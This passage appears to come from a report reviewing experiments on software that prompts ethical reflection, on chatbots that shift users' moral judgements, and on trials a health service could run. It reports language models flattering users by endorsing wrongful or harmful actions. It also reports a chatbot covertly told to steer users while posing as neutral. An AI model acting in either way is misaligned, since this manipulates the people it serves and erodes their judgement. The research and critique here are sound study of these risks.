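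Users' own ratings of their reflection are the easiest measure to collect and probably the worst. In *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 40 people wrote down their thoughts on a big decision, such as whether to have children. A chatbot introduced the topic and encouraged detail but gave no other help. Coders sorted the thoughts into seven kinds, including feelings, beliefs and other people's perspectives, and marked which thoughts the writer had elaborated on. On average, people covered 3.2 of the seven kinds, and about 80 per cent elaborated on fewer than half of their thoughts. Yet they rated the breadth of their reflection at 3.9 out of 5 and its depth at 4.0. They may have had thoughts they didn't type, but their ratings hardly varied even though their writing varied a great deal, so a tester could not use the ratings to tell careful users from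 careless ones.

Ratings were higher still for PerspectiveCoach, a chatbot for software developers. Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (*PerspectiveCoach*, 2026) gave 18 developers a real user's account of the online harassment of Muslim women during Eid. In sessions of about 45 minutes, the developers restated the account in their own words several times, with feedback from the chatbot. They rated the tool 4.74 out of 5 for helping them consider other perspectives.

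Olson and colleagues also measured how close each restatement was to the original. By the final attempt, the developers' overlap with the original vocabulary had risen by 27 per cent, but average similarity in meaning had fallen by 11 per cent. Similarity to a text is only a rough sign of understanding it, and no group of developers did the task without the chatbot. For comparison, four pairs of colleagues restated each other's experiences, and their first attempts were closer to the originals than the developers' were. However, they wrote about different incidents and could ask each other what they meant.

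Counting considerations is more objective, but a tester can easily misread the count. In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) used a program that paused when a user concentrated on one kind of consideration and asked why. The 62 users gave reasons on 232 occasions. In 28 per cent of these, the user had deliberately decided that this kind of consideration mattered most. On other occasions, users mentioned guilt, habit or the circumstances of the decision, or had no idea why. The program could not distinguish between the occasions in one group of 19, but users gave eight different kinds of reason for them. In the clinic case, a director who writes only about consent may have overlooked the villagers, or she may have considered them and concluded that consent settles the matter. A tester can ask her which, although people sometimes invent such explanations afterwards.

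What people write also depends on what the program asked. *Reflecti-Mate* compared two chatbots, each with 64 users. The first tracked which kinds of thought each user had neglected and asked about those, and its users used more emotional language than the other group. But the first chatbot's stock questions included "What emotions come up when you think about making this decision?", and anyone who answers that will use words for emotions. None of the users had to reach a decision, so the experiment cannot show whether either chatbot affected what people chose.

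Changed decisions are also a poor measure of deliberation, because a person can deliberate and keep her first choice, or may switch only because the question sounded disapproving.

Later performance without prompts is the best of the six measures, because the program can no longer supply the answer. It also takes the longest to collect, and few experiments include it.

### Early experiments on ethics

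In the early 2000s, researchers built a website that summarised moral philosophy in simple terms. They had students write a solution to a written case, some with the website and some without it. Students who used the website were more likely to identify the main issue, the privacy of personal information, and to write about respecting everyone's rights equally. The results for other moral concepts were mixed.

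This is encouraging, because spotting the main issue is part of moral awareness. The students' talk of rights is less impressive, since they had just read a page about rights. They also worked in a laboratory with the website in front of them, so the result does not show whether they would have noticed a privacy problem at work the following month.

In a 2008 study of moral behaviour, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely gave people number puzzles and paid them according to how many they said they had solved. Beforehand, some people tried to recall the Ten Commandments and others tried to recall ten books they had read at school. Among those who could cheat, the Ten Commandments group claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average than the book group. The experiment became famous, and it seemed to show that a simple reminder makes people more honest.

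In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication in which many laboratories followed the same plan. The main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people. People with a chance to cheat claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles after recalling the Ten Commandments, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. That range excludes anything close to the original effect. A related finding, that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom, also failed to replicate. The journal retracted the original paper on signing in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data.

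A buyer should therefore be sceptical of claims that a product can make staff honest with a pledge or a reminder. But we can learn little from these experiments about questions meant to make people think. Someone who overstates her score hasn't overlooked an issue, because she already knows she is cheating. A question might well help the health director, though, because she forgot the hospital patients.

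### Making people think before they accept advice

Most of the better experiments come from research on overreliance. Psychologists and designers use "cognitive forcing" to mean anything that makes a person think before she can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions. Participants looked at pictures of meals and decided which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three quarters of the time.

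Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. Another group had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, most of whom tried two of the designs.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
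| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking reduced overreliance while keeping the overall benefit of the advice. But when the AI was wrong, people who were made to think still did far worse than people who had no AI. Wrong advice with an explanation lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forced thinking reduced that loss by 19 points. A hospital that worries mainly about rare but serious mistakes may do better to withhold the advice than to add a pause before it.

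The three versions did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment does not provide evidence that having users record a provisional choice before they see a recommendation works better than a 30-second wait.

The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy thinking. When the AI was wrong, their rate of fully correct decisions rose from 2 to 11 per cent with forced thinking. For everyone else it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could easily be chance. Prompts may therefore do little for an organisation's least reflective staff, even if it bought them for that purpose.

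A later experiment was less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompts. People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, significantly fewer than those who answered the what-if questions. But none of the three prompted groups did significantly better than the group with no prompts. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group with no prompts, so it is uncertain whether looking for assumptions helped.

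Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although these questions worked less well. Ghosh and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on a scale of open-minded thinking were less likely to change their rating of the AI's work after the prompts. They may have looked more carefully the first time. A tester who treated every change of mind as a sign of openness would have wrongly ranked these people as less open-minded than the others.

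Ratings sometimes match results. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people who saw explanations found the AI more helpful than those who saw only recommendations did, and they also got more answers right, 74 per cent against 68. But a tester has to measure the results to know whether the ratings match them.

Making users do more work doesn't always help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which some participants received only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people given no explanation, but more often than people given a full one. When a user lacks a fact, such as how many patients refused screening last year, the program should just give it to her.

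### Explanations put as questions

A program can also turn an explanation into a question. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether the logic of statements on divisive topics was sound. Some had no help, some read an AI's explanation, and some read a question containing the same relevant information. Those who read the question were best at recognizing flawed statements.

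This is the closest experimental support for a questioning system, and the task is part of deliberation, since weighing reasons requires recognizing bad ones. However, the AI in this experiment was always right, so its questions were reliable hints that something was wrong, and people may have learned to treat them that way. The health director's program will sometimes question a good reason, and she will need to be able to answer and carry on.

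The thesis *The Effects of Falsification Machines on the Quality of Clinical Decision-Making* tested a program that argues against the user's diagnosis, similar to Haselager and colleagues' reflection machine. Medical students used decision support with either this program or questions unrelated to the case. The program may have affected their final decisions, and they seemed to prefer it, but the sample was too small for firm conclusions. The comparison group is still a good idea because it separates the effect of a relevant question from that of any interruption.

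### A chatbot told to encourage reflection

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that began inside the British government, ran a much larger trial. According to BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answered questions designed to trigger four well-known biases, followed by a moral dilemma. One group had no chatbot. A second could consult one, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth group also had to send a message, but their chatbot had instructions to ask questions and not to give answers.

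One of the biases was the sunk cost fallacy, in which people stick with something because they have already paid for it. Participants chose between a hotel meeting room they had booked and a better one that was free. Without a chatbot, people who had paid in full were 29 percentage points more likely to choose the hotel than people who had paid a small deposit. Compulsory use of the ordinary chatbot cut this gap to 16 points. It also reduced two of the other biases but made people more susceptible to the fourth, in which a useless extra option makes a similar one look attractive. The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce any of the four. On these questions, which had a correct answer, the chatbot that could simply give advice usually helped more.

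The moral dilemma was the trolley problem. In one version, Denise can switch a runaway train to another track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, Frank can save five people by shoving a large man in front of the train. Most people approve of switching and disapprove of shoving. The gap in approval was about 71 percentage points without a chatbot and about 56 with the reflective chatbot. BIT suggests that the chatbot made people consider how similar the cases are and so decide more consistently.

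That is plausible, but the figures also allow a less favourable reading. Judging by BIT's regression results, approval of switching barely changed, while approval of shoving rose from about 14 to about 27 per cent. A Kantian would say that the cases differ, because Frank uses the man as a means, and that people who treat them alike are mistaken. The regression also appears to compare people who saw Frank's case first with other people who saw Denise's case first. Such a comparison cannot show that any one person's answers became more consistent.

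### How drop-out can imitate an effect

A more basic problem with the trial was that completion rates differed between groups. In the group without a chatbot, 94 per cent of those who started finished the survey properly, compared with only 65 per cent in the group with the reflective chatbot. People who finished were on average younger than those who left, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income.

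Suppose, for example, that 100 people start in each group, and 40 in each are careful thinkers whatever software they use. If only careless thinkers drop out, careful thinkers make up 40 of the 94 people who finish without the chatbot (43 per cent) and 40 of the 65 who finish with it (62 per cent). The chatbot appears to raise the share of careful thinkers by 19 percentage points, but only because more careless thinkers left that group.

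BIT acknowledged this and recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about who had left. It removed people from the groups that had kept more of their members until the groups were comparable, choosing those whose removal would change the result the most. Under these assumptions, several results, including the one on the trolley problem, could shrink greatly or reverse. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the reflective chatbot changed moral judgement, though the dropout is fairly good evidence that many people will stop using such a chatbot if they are free to leave.

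### Socratic dialogue about politics

*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants on contested American policies. In the first, a chatbot held a Socratic dialogue with some participants, prompting them to set out the arguments for their position on gun regulation related to mental health. Others wrote down their reflections, had an AI help them manage their emotions, or had an AI correct their grammar. People with extreme positions moderated them more after the Socratic dialogue than after any of the alternatives.

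The second experiment compared the dialogue with grammar correction on three topics: abortion, handguns and voter identity checks. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also gave more money to causes associated with the other side and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Both are better evidence than an answer on a scale. The effect was largest for abortion, the topic on which the two parties' supporters had agreed most at the start.

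Becoming more moderate is not the same as deliberating, since an extreme position may be the right one. But an analysis of what people wrote found that they considered more alternative perspectives, which is part of weighing reasons on more than one side. Their arguments did not get better. The effects were concentrated among people who were unsure of their views and easily influenced by cues from political elites. Some of them may have taken a request for reasons as a sign that they should back down. Participants in every group felt equally in control, but that doesn't rule this out.

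### What remains without the software

At the end of the BIT trial, all participants answered two new bias questions without a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly, even though the ordinary chatbot had reduced one of the two biases a few minutes earlier. In the Stanford experiments, only some of the moderation remained after a month, and very little spread to issues people had not discussed.

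In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern for false news. Talking with an AI persuaded people to give up mistaken beliefs but did not make them better at recognizing misinformation on their own. A health manager could likewise accept that one plan ignores consent and then overlook the same problem in the next.

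Some designs do seem to teach their users. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compared the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably have given. These improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did. For an ethical question, the program could have the user write her reasons first and then show her how someone who chose differently might have reasoned. It would have to avoid implying that the other person was right.

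### How far the results carry over to ethics

Only four of these experiments concern ethics. The experiment with the students' website found that students noticed more, but the effect of moral reminders failed to replicate, the PerspectiveCoach study had no comparison group, and heavy drop-out undermined the trolley problem experiment in BIT's trial. Any confident claim about ethical prompts must therefore also rest on evidence from experiments on meals, writing tasks and politics.

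Some of this evidence probably carries over to ethical advice. People follow wrong advice about carbohydrates because they don't check it, and a tired doctor may follow a wrong ethical ranking for the same reason. Forced thinking should help most where the ethical advice rests on a fact she can verify, for example if the program has recorded a patient's refusal of treatment as consent. How much someone enjoys thinking is a fairly stable personality trait, so its effect on who benefits is also likely to carry over.

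The accuracy figures don't carry over to ethical decisions, because there is no known correct answer when a director rejects the advice to choose Plan A and must decide between Plans B and C. People may also be more stubborn about moral views than about ingredients, or more anxious to look good. The political experiments are closer to ethics because the participants had values at stake, but they measured movement towards the centre, which a health board has no reason to want from its managers.

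### Time, abandonment and ignored alerts

Prompts take time. In BIT's trial, the median participant took about six minutes without a chatbot and nearly ten with the reflective chatbot, partly because its replies took up to ten seconds to appear. A manager who makes 20 decisions a week with the software might accept an extra minute on each if it prevents one bad plan a year, but someone should calculate whether the benefit justifies the added time.

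Prompts also annoy people. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), Buçinca recalls that participants disliked the forced thinking. Another researcher quoted there expects professionals in fields like medicine and law to tolerate it better than users of consumer products, who typically abandon a system that makes demands on them. In *Reflecti-Mate*, ten of the 128 users complained that the chatbot only asked questions or that they had expected advice as well. Staff can't leave their employer's software as easily as volunteers can leave a survey, so they are more likely to keep using it and answer the prompts with "n/a".

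Hospital prescribing software has warned doctors about allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs for decades. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these warnings and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them. However, when Karen Nanji and colleagues examined a sample of overrides in outpatient care in 2014, they judged about half of them appropriate because the warnings were irrelevant.

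Doctors who see many irrelevant warnings may stop reading the relevant ones. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that doctors became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. If ethical questions followed the same pattern, and half of users seriously answered a question that appeared alone, only about a quarter of users would do so when it was the third on the screen.

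Users might pay more attention to ethical questions than to drug warnings because the questions appear less often, or less attention because they take longer to answer and skipping one doesn't put a life at immediate risk. A one-hour experiment cannot settle this because every prompt is still new to the participants. To find out, an organisation has to observe its own users for months.

### A trial that an organisation could run

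The health service could run such a trial with its managers. The trial would need three groups, because comparing prompts with no prompts can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of slowing down.

| Group | What managers see before confirming a decision |
|---|---|
| Usual software | Nothing extra |
| Neutral writing | A request to summarise the chosen plan, which takes about as long as the questions |
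| Questions | The prompts that the health service is thinking of adopting |

The service should assign whole teams to groups at random, since managers who share an office will talk about the questions. Before the trial, every manager works through a few short written decisions without prompts and without being told the exercise concerns ethics. After a month, they do this again with their group's software. The delayed test comes at nine months, when every manager has been back on the usual software for three months.

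Some of the written decisions should contain a hidden moral problem. For example, a plan might save money by moving all appointments online, which would shut out patients without internet access. Other decisions should contain only a budgeting problem. If a group raises moral objections to 60 per cent of the decisions with a moral problem and 50 per cent of those without one, its members have mostly learned to object whether or not there is a moral problem. Some of the hidden problems should be ones that the program's questions never mention, in case the prompts have made managers slower to notice them.

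After each choice, the manager explains her reasons and names the best argument for an option she rejected. She then receives a relevant piece of information, such as a survey in which most patients without internet access said they would stop coming, and an irrelevant one, such as news that a colleague she likes supports the plan. After each, she can revise her choice or her confidence in it. Two people with different moral views should mark her reasons without knowing which group she was in, and report how often they agreed.

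The service should choose one main measure in advance, and the best candidate is the share of hidden moral problems that managers raise in the delayed test. Suppose each manager gets one such problem and 30 per cent would notice it anyway. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 45 per cent, the service needs about 160 managers in each group. Randomly assigning whole teams might raise this to about 230, because colleagues tend to resemble one another, and allowing for one in five to drop out brings it to about 290. Few organisations have that many managers. With 40 in each group, a trial could reliably detect only roughly a doubling, from 30 to 60 per cent, even if managers were assigned individually. Several hospitals could pool their managers, or each manager could work through more cases, though extra cases only partly make up for having fewer managers.

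The service should keep following managers who stop using the program and count them in the group they started in. If many leave anyway, it should report the worst-case figures, as BIT did. During the six months of normal use, it can record how long users spend on the prompts and how many answers are blank or copied from an earlier decision. A rise in copied answers between the first month and the sixth would suggest that users had stopped reading the prompts.

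The service should decide before the trial what it will do with each result. If the neutral writing group does as well as the questions group, the pause was enough, and the service can use the simpler design. If the questions help only while they are on the screen, they work as a reminder, and the service has to keep showing and updating them. If managers in the questions group notice fewer problems in the delayed test than they did before the trial, while the other groups notice about as many as before, the service should withdraw the questions, even if the managers rated them highly.

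## Testing whether a built-in framework changes users' judgements

A manager could do well in every part of that trial, noticing more moral problems and giving better reasons for her choices. But after months with a program that asks mainly about total benefit, she might also have started to judge plans mainly by total benefit, without the trial measuring that change. To detect this kind of steering, a tester has to compare systems that differ only in their framework.

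### Two chatbots with opposite views

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, by Lyu, Kim and colleagues, comes closest to such a comparison. The team instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from duties and another to argue from utility. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the team randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. They discussed each dilemma with it, for two or three exchanges on average, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

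For each dilemma, participants judge whether a harmful act is appropriate. People may have different reasons for accepting a harm that does more good than bad. One person may care about the overall outcome, while another may not be much bothered by harm. Counting how often people accept such harms would not separate these reasons, so the team used process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013.

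The method needs two kinds of dilemma. In ten of the 20 dilemmas, the harm does enough good that a utilitarian would accept it, but a deontologist would reject it. In the other ten, a similar harm does too little good, so both would reject it. For example, a hospital might secretly test a patient's blood to stop an epidemic in the first kind, and to save a nurse a phone call in the second.

The method assumes that a person's answer follows the consequences with probability *U*. When it doesn't, it follows the duty not to harm with probability *D*. When it follows neither, the person accepts the harm. The chance that she rejects the harm is therefore:

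- *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D* when the two theories agree;
- (1 − *U*) × *D* when they conflict.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *U*, and dividing the second line by (1 − *U*) gives *D*:

- *U* = share rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they conflict
- *D* = share rejected when they conflict ÷ (1 − *U*)

Suppose two managers, Ruth and Omar, each reject the harm in five of the ten dilemmas where the theories conflict. In the ten where the theories agree, Ruth rejects it in nine and Omar in six. Ruth's *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her *D* is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Omar's *U* is 0.1, and his *D* is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. A test that used only the dilemmas where the theories conflict would rate them the same, but Omar has less of both inclinations, because he often accepts harm even when it does little good.

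If Ruth then used the utility chatbot and rejected only three of the conflicts, her *U* would rise to 0.6 and her *D* would fall slightly, to 0.75. Most of the change would show up as a stronger concern for consequences.

The formula fails for someone who answers every dilemma as a perfect utilitarian, because *U* is then 1 and calculating *D* requires dividing by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one such person from this study and four from the next. If these people had talked to the utility chatbot, excluding them made its effect look smaller.

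### What changed, and for how long

The table gives average scores on a standardised scale, where 0 is roughly the study's overall average and 1 is about one standard deviation above it.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duties | Utility | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utility | Duty | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
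| Utility | Utility | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each group moved towards its chatbot's framework, and its inclination towards the other framework did not change significantly. Straight after the conversations, the groups differed by *d* = 0.90 on duty and 0.98 on utility, where *d* is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. A *d* of 0.90 means the average user of the duties chatbot scored higher on duty than about 82 per cent of the other group. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 on duty and 0.73 on utility.

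These are large effects for a single session. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalised the arguments, and that the shift towards utility lasts better than the shift towards duty. The evidence for the difference in how long the shifts last is weak. Over the two weeks, the duty score fell by 0.23, which was statistically significant, and the utility score fell by 0.16, which was not. But the two falls are close in size, and the fact that only one was significant doesn't show that they differ.

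The first conclusion is also uncertain, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who decided with the chatbot's help that a particular sacrifice was wrong may later have repeated that answer from memory. New dilemmas in the last session would have shown whether she had changed how she judges such cases.

The study also had no group that used a chatbot without a framework. Discussing dilemmas with any chatbot might change people's answers, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of each group's change came from its chatbot's framework. Still, the two groups moved in different directions, so the framework must have made some difference.

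### From dilemmas to public policy

In the second study, Lyu and colleagues looked for effects beyond the dilemmas. They assigned 274 Americans to the duties chatbot, the utility chatbot or no chatbot. After judging the dilemmas, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it.

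Compared with people who had no chatbot, users of the duties chatbot scored higher on duty (*d* = 0.77) and lower on utility (*d* = −0.75). Users of the utility chatbot scored higher on utility (*d* = 0.67) and about the same on duty.

The team then estimated how much of each chatbot's influence on people's policy views passed through these inclinations. A stronger sense of duty was associated with lower agreement on ten of the 11 policies and lower voting intention on all of them. The estimated drop in agreement was about half a point for abortion rights and a fifth of a point for enforced quarantine. The utility chatbot had no significant effect through these inclinations on any policy.

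The policies come from both political sides and include gun restrictions and abortion rights as well as the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of duties worry more about endorsing something wrong than about failing to do good, so they prefer to leave things as they are. If so, managers in a health service whose software presents arguments based on duties might be more willing to reject any new plan, including a harmless one like Plan C in the clinic case.

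Another possible explanation is that people who got high duty scores by saying no to many proposals kept saying no when the policies appeared. A tester could check this by wording half the policies so that a vote in favour keeps things as they are. The estimates also cover only the part of the influence that passed through the inclination scores, so they don't show that users of the duties chatbot liked the policies less overall.

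### A chatbot that pushed in both directions

Some of the duties chatbot's users would have become stricter, and others may already have been strict. Teng and colleagues instead chose which way to push each person's judgement in each case. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each of four ratings, they discussed the act for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to try to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below it. After each of the other four, they chatted about neutral subjects like cats and dogs.

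When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Neither change over those two weeks was significant, so the data are just as compatible with an effect that stayed the same as with the growth that Teng and colleagues report.

Regression to the mean is a bigger problem. Suppose someone usually rates an act at 6 but gives it 8 on the first day because she is in a bad mood. Two weeks later she will probably give it something closer to 6, whatever the chatbot told her. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and they would tend to drift that way anyway.

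The team checked for this by separating the neutral-chat cases into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings changed much during the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. By the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral-chat cases had fallen too, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered had stayed about the same. The team reads this as proof that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the gap between the persuaded cases and the others narrowed, which is hard to reconcile with a growing effect.

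The participants' wish to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently than their ratings. A person may call an act less immoral without treating anyone differently, so a tester should measure decisions as well as ratings.

For designers of questioning systems, the instructions are the most worrying part. They described the chatbot as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it to raise considerations through questions and comparisons, without judging the user or revealing which way it was pushing. A system can evidently steer users without giving a verdict. Participants found this chatbot about as convincing as the neutral one, and Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the influence. That is possible, but people can like a chatbot and still realise that it is trying to change their minds. Asking participants directly at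 the end would have been a better check.

### Advice with and without reasons

People who move towards advice may have weighed the adviser's reasons, or they may have accepted the recommendation without weighing them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tried to distinguish the two by giving 1,269 people the bridge version of the trolley problem. Participants read an answer that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, either for or against pushing a stranger off the bridge. For some, the team removed the argument and left only the recommendation. Some participants knew the advice came from ChatGPT, and others thought it came from an unnamed "moral advisor".

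| Advice | Thought pushing was right, if advised to push | Thought pushing was right, if advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Reasons made the advice seem more plausible but did not make people follow it more often. The team suspects that people accept advice to escape a painful choice and convince themselves afterwards that it was sound. In the published version, *Justification optional*, they say only that advice "might offer" such an escape. Their caution is sensible, because the study tested only one dilemma and its main arguments are easy to guess. Anyone who reads "push him" knows that the reason is to save five people. Reasons could matter more when users can't work them out themselves, for instance if a program recommended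 Plan C over Plan B. The study also had no group without advice, so the table can't show how far each recommendation moved people from their own view.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found similar results when they asked people to choose between their own interests and someone else's in everyday dilemmas. Participants trusted a human philosopher more than an AI, but the same advice persuaded them equally whether it was attributed to the philosopher or the AI. In a second study, participants first saw a language model give either good or irrelevant answers, which made no difference to how much its later moral advice persuaded them. In a third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

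Landes and colleagues infer that users judge each reply separately and accept it if it seems good enough. Philosophers wouldn't quite call this deference, since someone who defers to an authority should care whether it is reliable. In some ways it is worse, because users neither check the adviser's record nor make much use of its reasons. The only encouraging result, the one for absurd reasons, suggests that a written justification can protect users when it is visibly bad, but language models now write fluent justifications for almost anything.

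The gap between trust and influence also appears across countries. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human advisers more than AI but still moved towards the AI's advice, especially when that advice appealed to duties. A supplier therefore can't cite users' scepticism in a survey as evidence that its system doesn't influence them.

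### Software that agrees with its user

A designer who fears imposing a framework may let the software adopt the user's own view, which leads to the opposite failure, sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models for this. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, some involving lying or forgery.

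The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Afterwards, users of the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends than users of the other chatbot. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Neither the warmth of the reply's tone nor telling people that it came from an AI made a significant difference.

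People also trusted the flattering replies more and wanted to use the system again. A company that tunes its software to user ratings could therefore unintentionally make it more flattering.

The experiments compared flattery with replies that disagreed with the user and did not include a group that received no reply, so some of the gap may come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise. A buyer can check a current product by describing the clinic case twice, first as a director who favours Plan A and then as one who favours Plan C. If the software praises both choices, it is flattering the user.

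### How far this applies to tables and question lists

None of these experiments tested a criteria table or a fixed list of questions. A table may steer users less than a chatbot does, because it shows everyone the same thing, while a chatbot can answer objections and choose arguments to suit the user. But Krügel's participants only read a short text, and a recommendation without reasons influenced them as much as the full argument. A program that displays "Plan A: 78, Plan B: 64" gives much the same kind of advice as a recommendation without reasons.

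Tables also have a safeguard that a bare recommendation lacks, because the health director can see that Plan A scores badly on consent and ask why that counted for so little. Whether she notices and asks probably depends on how much time she has and whether the total stands out more than the rows beneath it.

A fixed question list can't push high ratings down and low ratings up as Teng's chatbot did, because it doesn't respond to the user's view. It influences users through which considerations it raises and how often. This effect may be slight in one session, but over a year of weekly decisions it could exceed any effect in these experiments, which lasted about an hour. It could also fade as users stop reading the questions.

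The participants also had little at stake. A doctor who has to face the patient's family may hold to her own view more firmly than someone judging a hypothetical trolley problem, but she may also be more tired and more willing to accept an answer.

### When a shift is learning

Users' judgements may move towards the built-in framework because they have learned something, and a system that prevented such changes would be useless. For example, a program's question might make the health director see the objection to screening patients without their consent, and she might then keep raising consent in later decisions.

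The difference is whether she trusted the program or judged its reasons for herself, though Landes and colleagues note that people can do both at once. Asking the director for her reasons helps only a little, since she can repeat the program's words. Giving her a case where the reason doesn't apply reveals more. For example, consent matters much less for an anonymous count of the patients the hospital treated last year than it does for a medical test. A director who has understood the objection will see this, but one who has only picked up a habit may object just as strongly to the count.

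Her reaction to finding out how the program works is another clue. If she learns that it was instructed to argue from duties and still thinks the argument about consent is good, that is evidence that she learned something. If she feels tricked, she should reconsider her new view, though it may still be right.

Users of the duties chatbot and users of the utility chatbot ended up further apart in their judgements, even though every argument the chatbots gave may have been sound. A user who hears only one side of a debate can learn from each argument and still come away with a lopsided view.

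### A test for steering

The health service could test for steering with four groups of managers. Two groups would use versions of the program that are identical except that one argues from total benefit and the other from duties. The third group's version would present the same facts and take the same time to use but favour no framework, and the fourth group would have no program. Everyone would judge a new set of cases, without the program, before the trial, after a month of use, and two months after they stopped.

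As in process dissociation, the cases should come in two kinds. In some, the plan with the larger total ignores consent. In others, ignoring consent gains almost nothing. The service can then tell whether managers have started to care more about totals or less about consent. Suppose the share who prefer the larger total in the first kind of case changes like this:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
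|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 50% | 62% | +12 |
| Duties | 50% | 41% | −9 |
| No framework | 50% | 53% | +3 |
| No program | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the third group, using the program by itself moves people 3 points towards totals. Compared with that group, the total-benefit version adds 9 points and the duties version takes away 12. Without the third group, the service would have overestimated the effect of the total-benefit version and underestimated that of the duties version.

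Averages can miss flattery because, if a program makes supporters of Plan A surer of Plan A and supporters of Plan C surer of Plan C, the two changes may cancel out. So the service should also check whether managers became more extreme in the direction they already leaned. To test whether managers are learning, it can include cases where the framework's usual reason fails, such as a plan whose large total counts the same patients twice.

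To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.5 between two groups, such a trial needs about 64 managers in each group. To detect *d* = 0.2, which is more realistic for a table, it needs about 390 in each. A supplier with many customers could recruit this many managers more easily than one health service could, and a buyer can reasonably ask why it hasn't done so. Whoever runs the trial should tell the managers that the versions differ, and afterwards show them the arguments they missed.

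### Four remedies and their evidence

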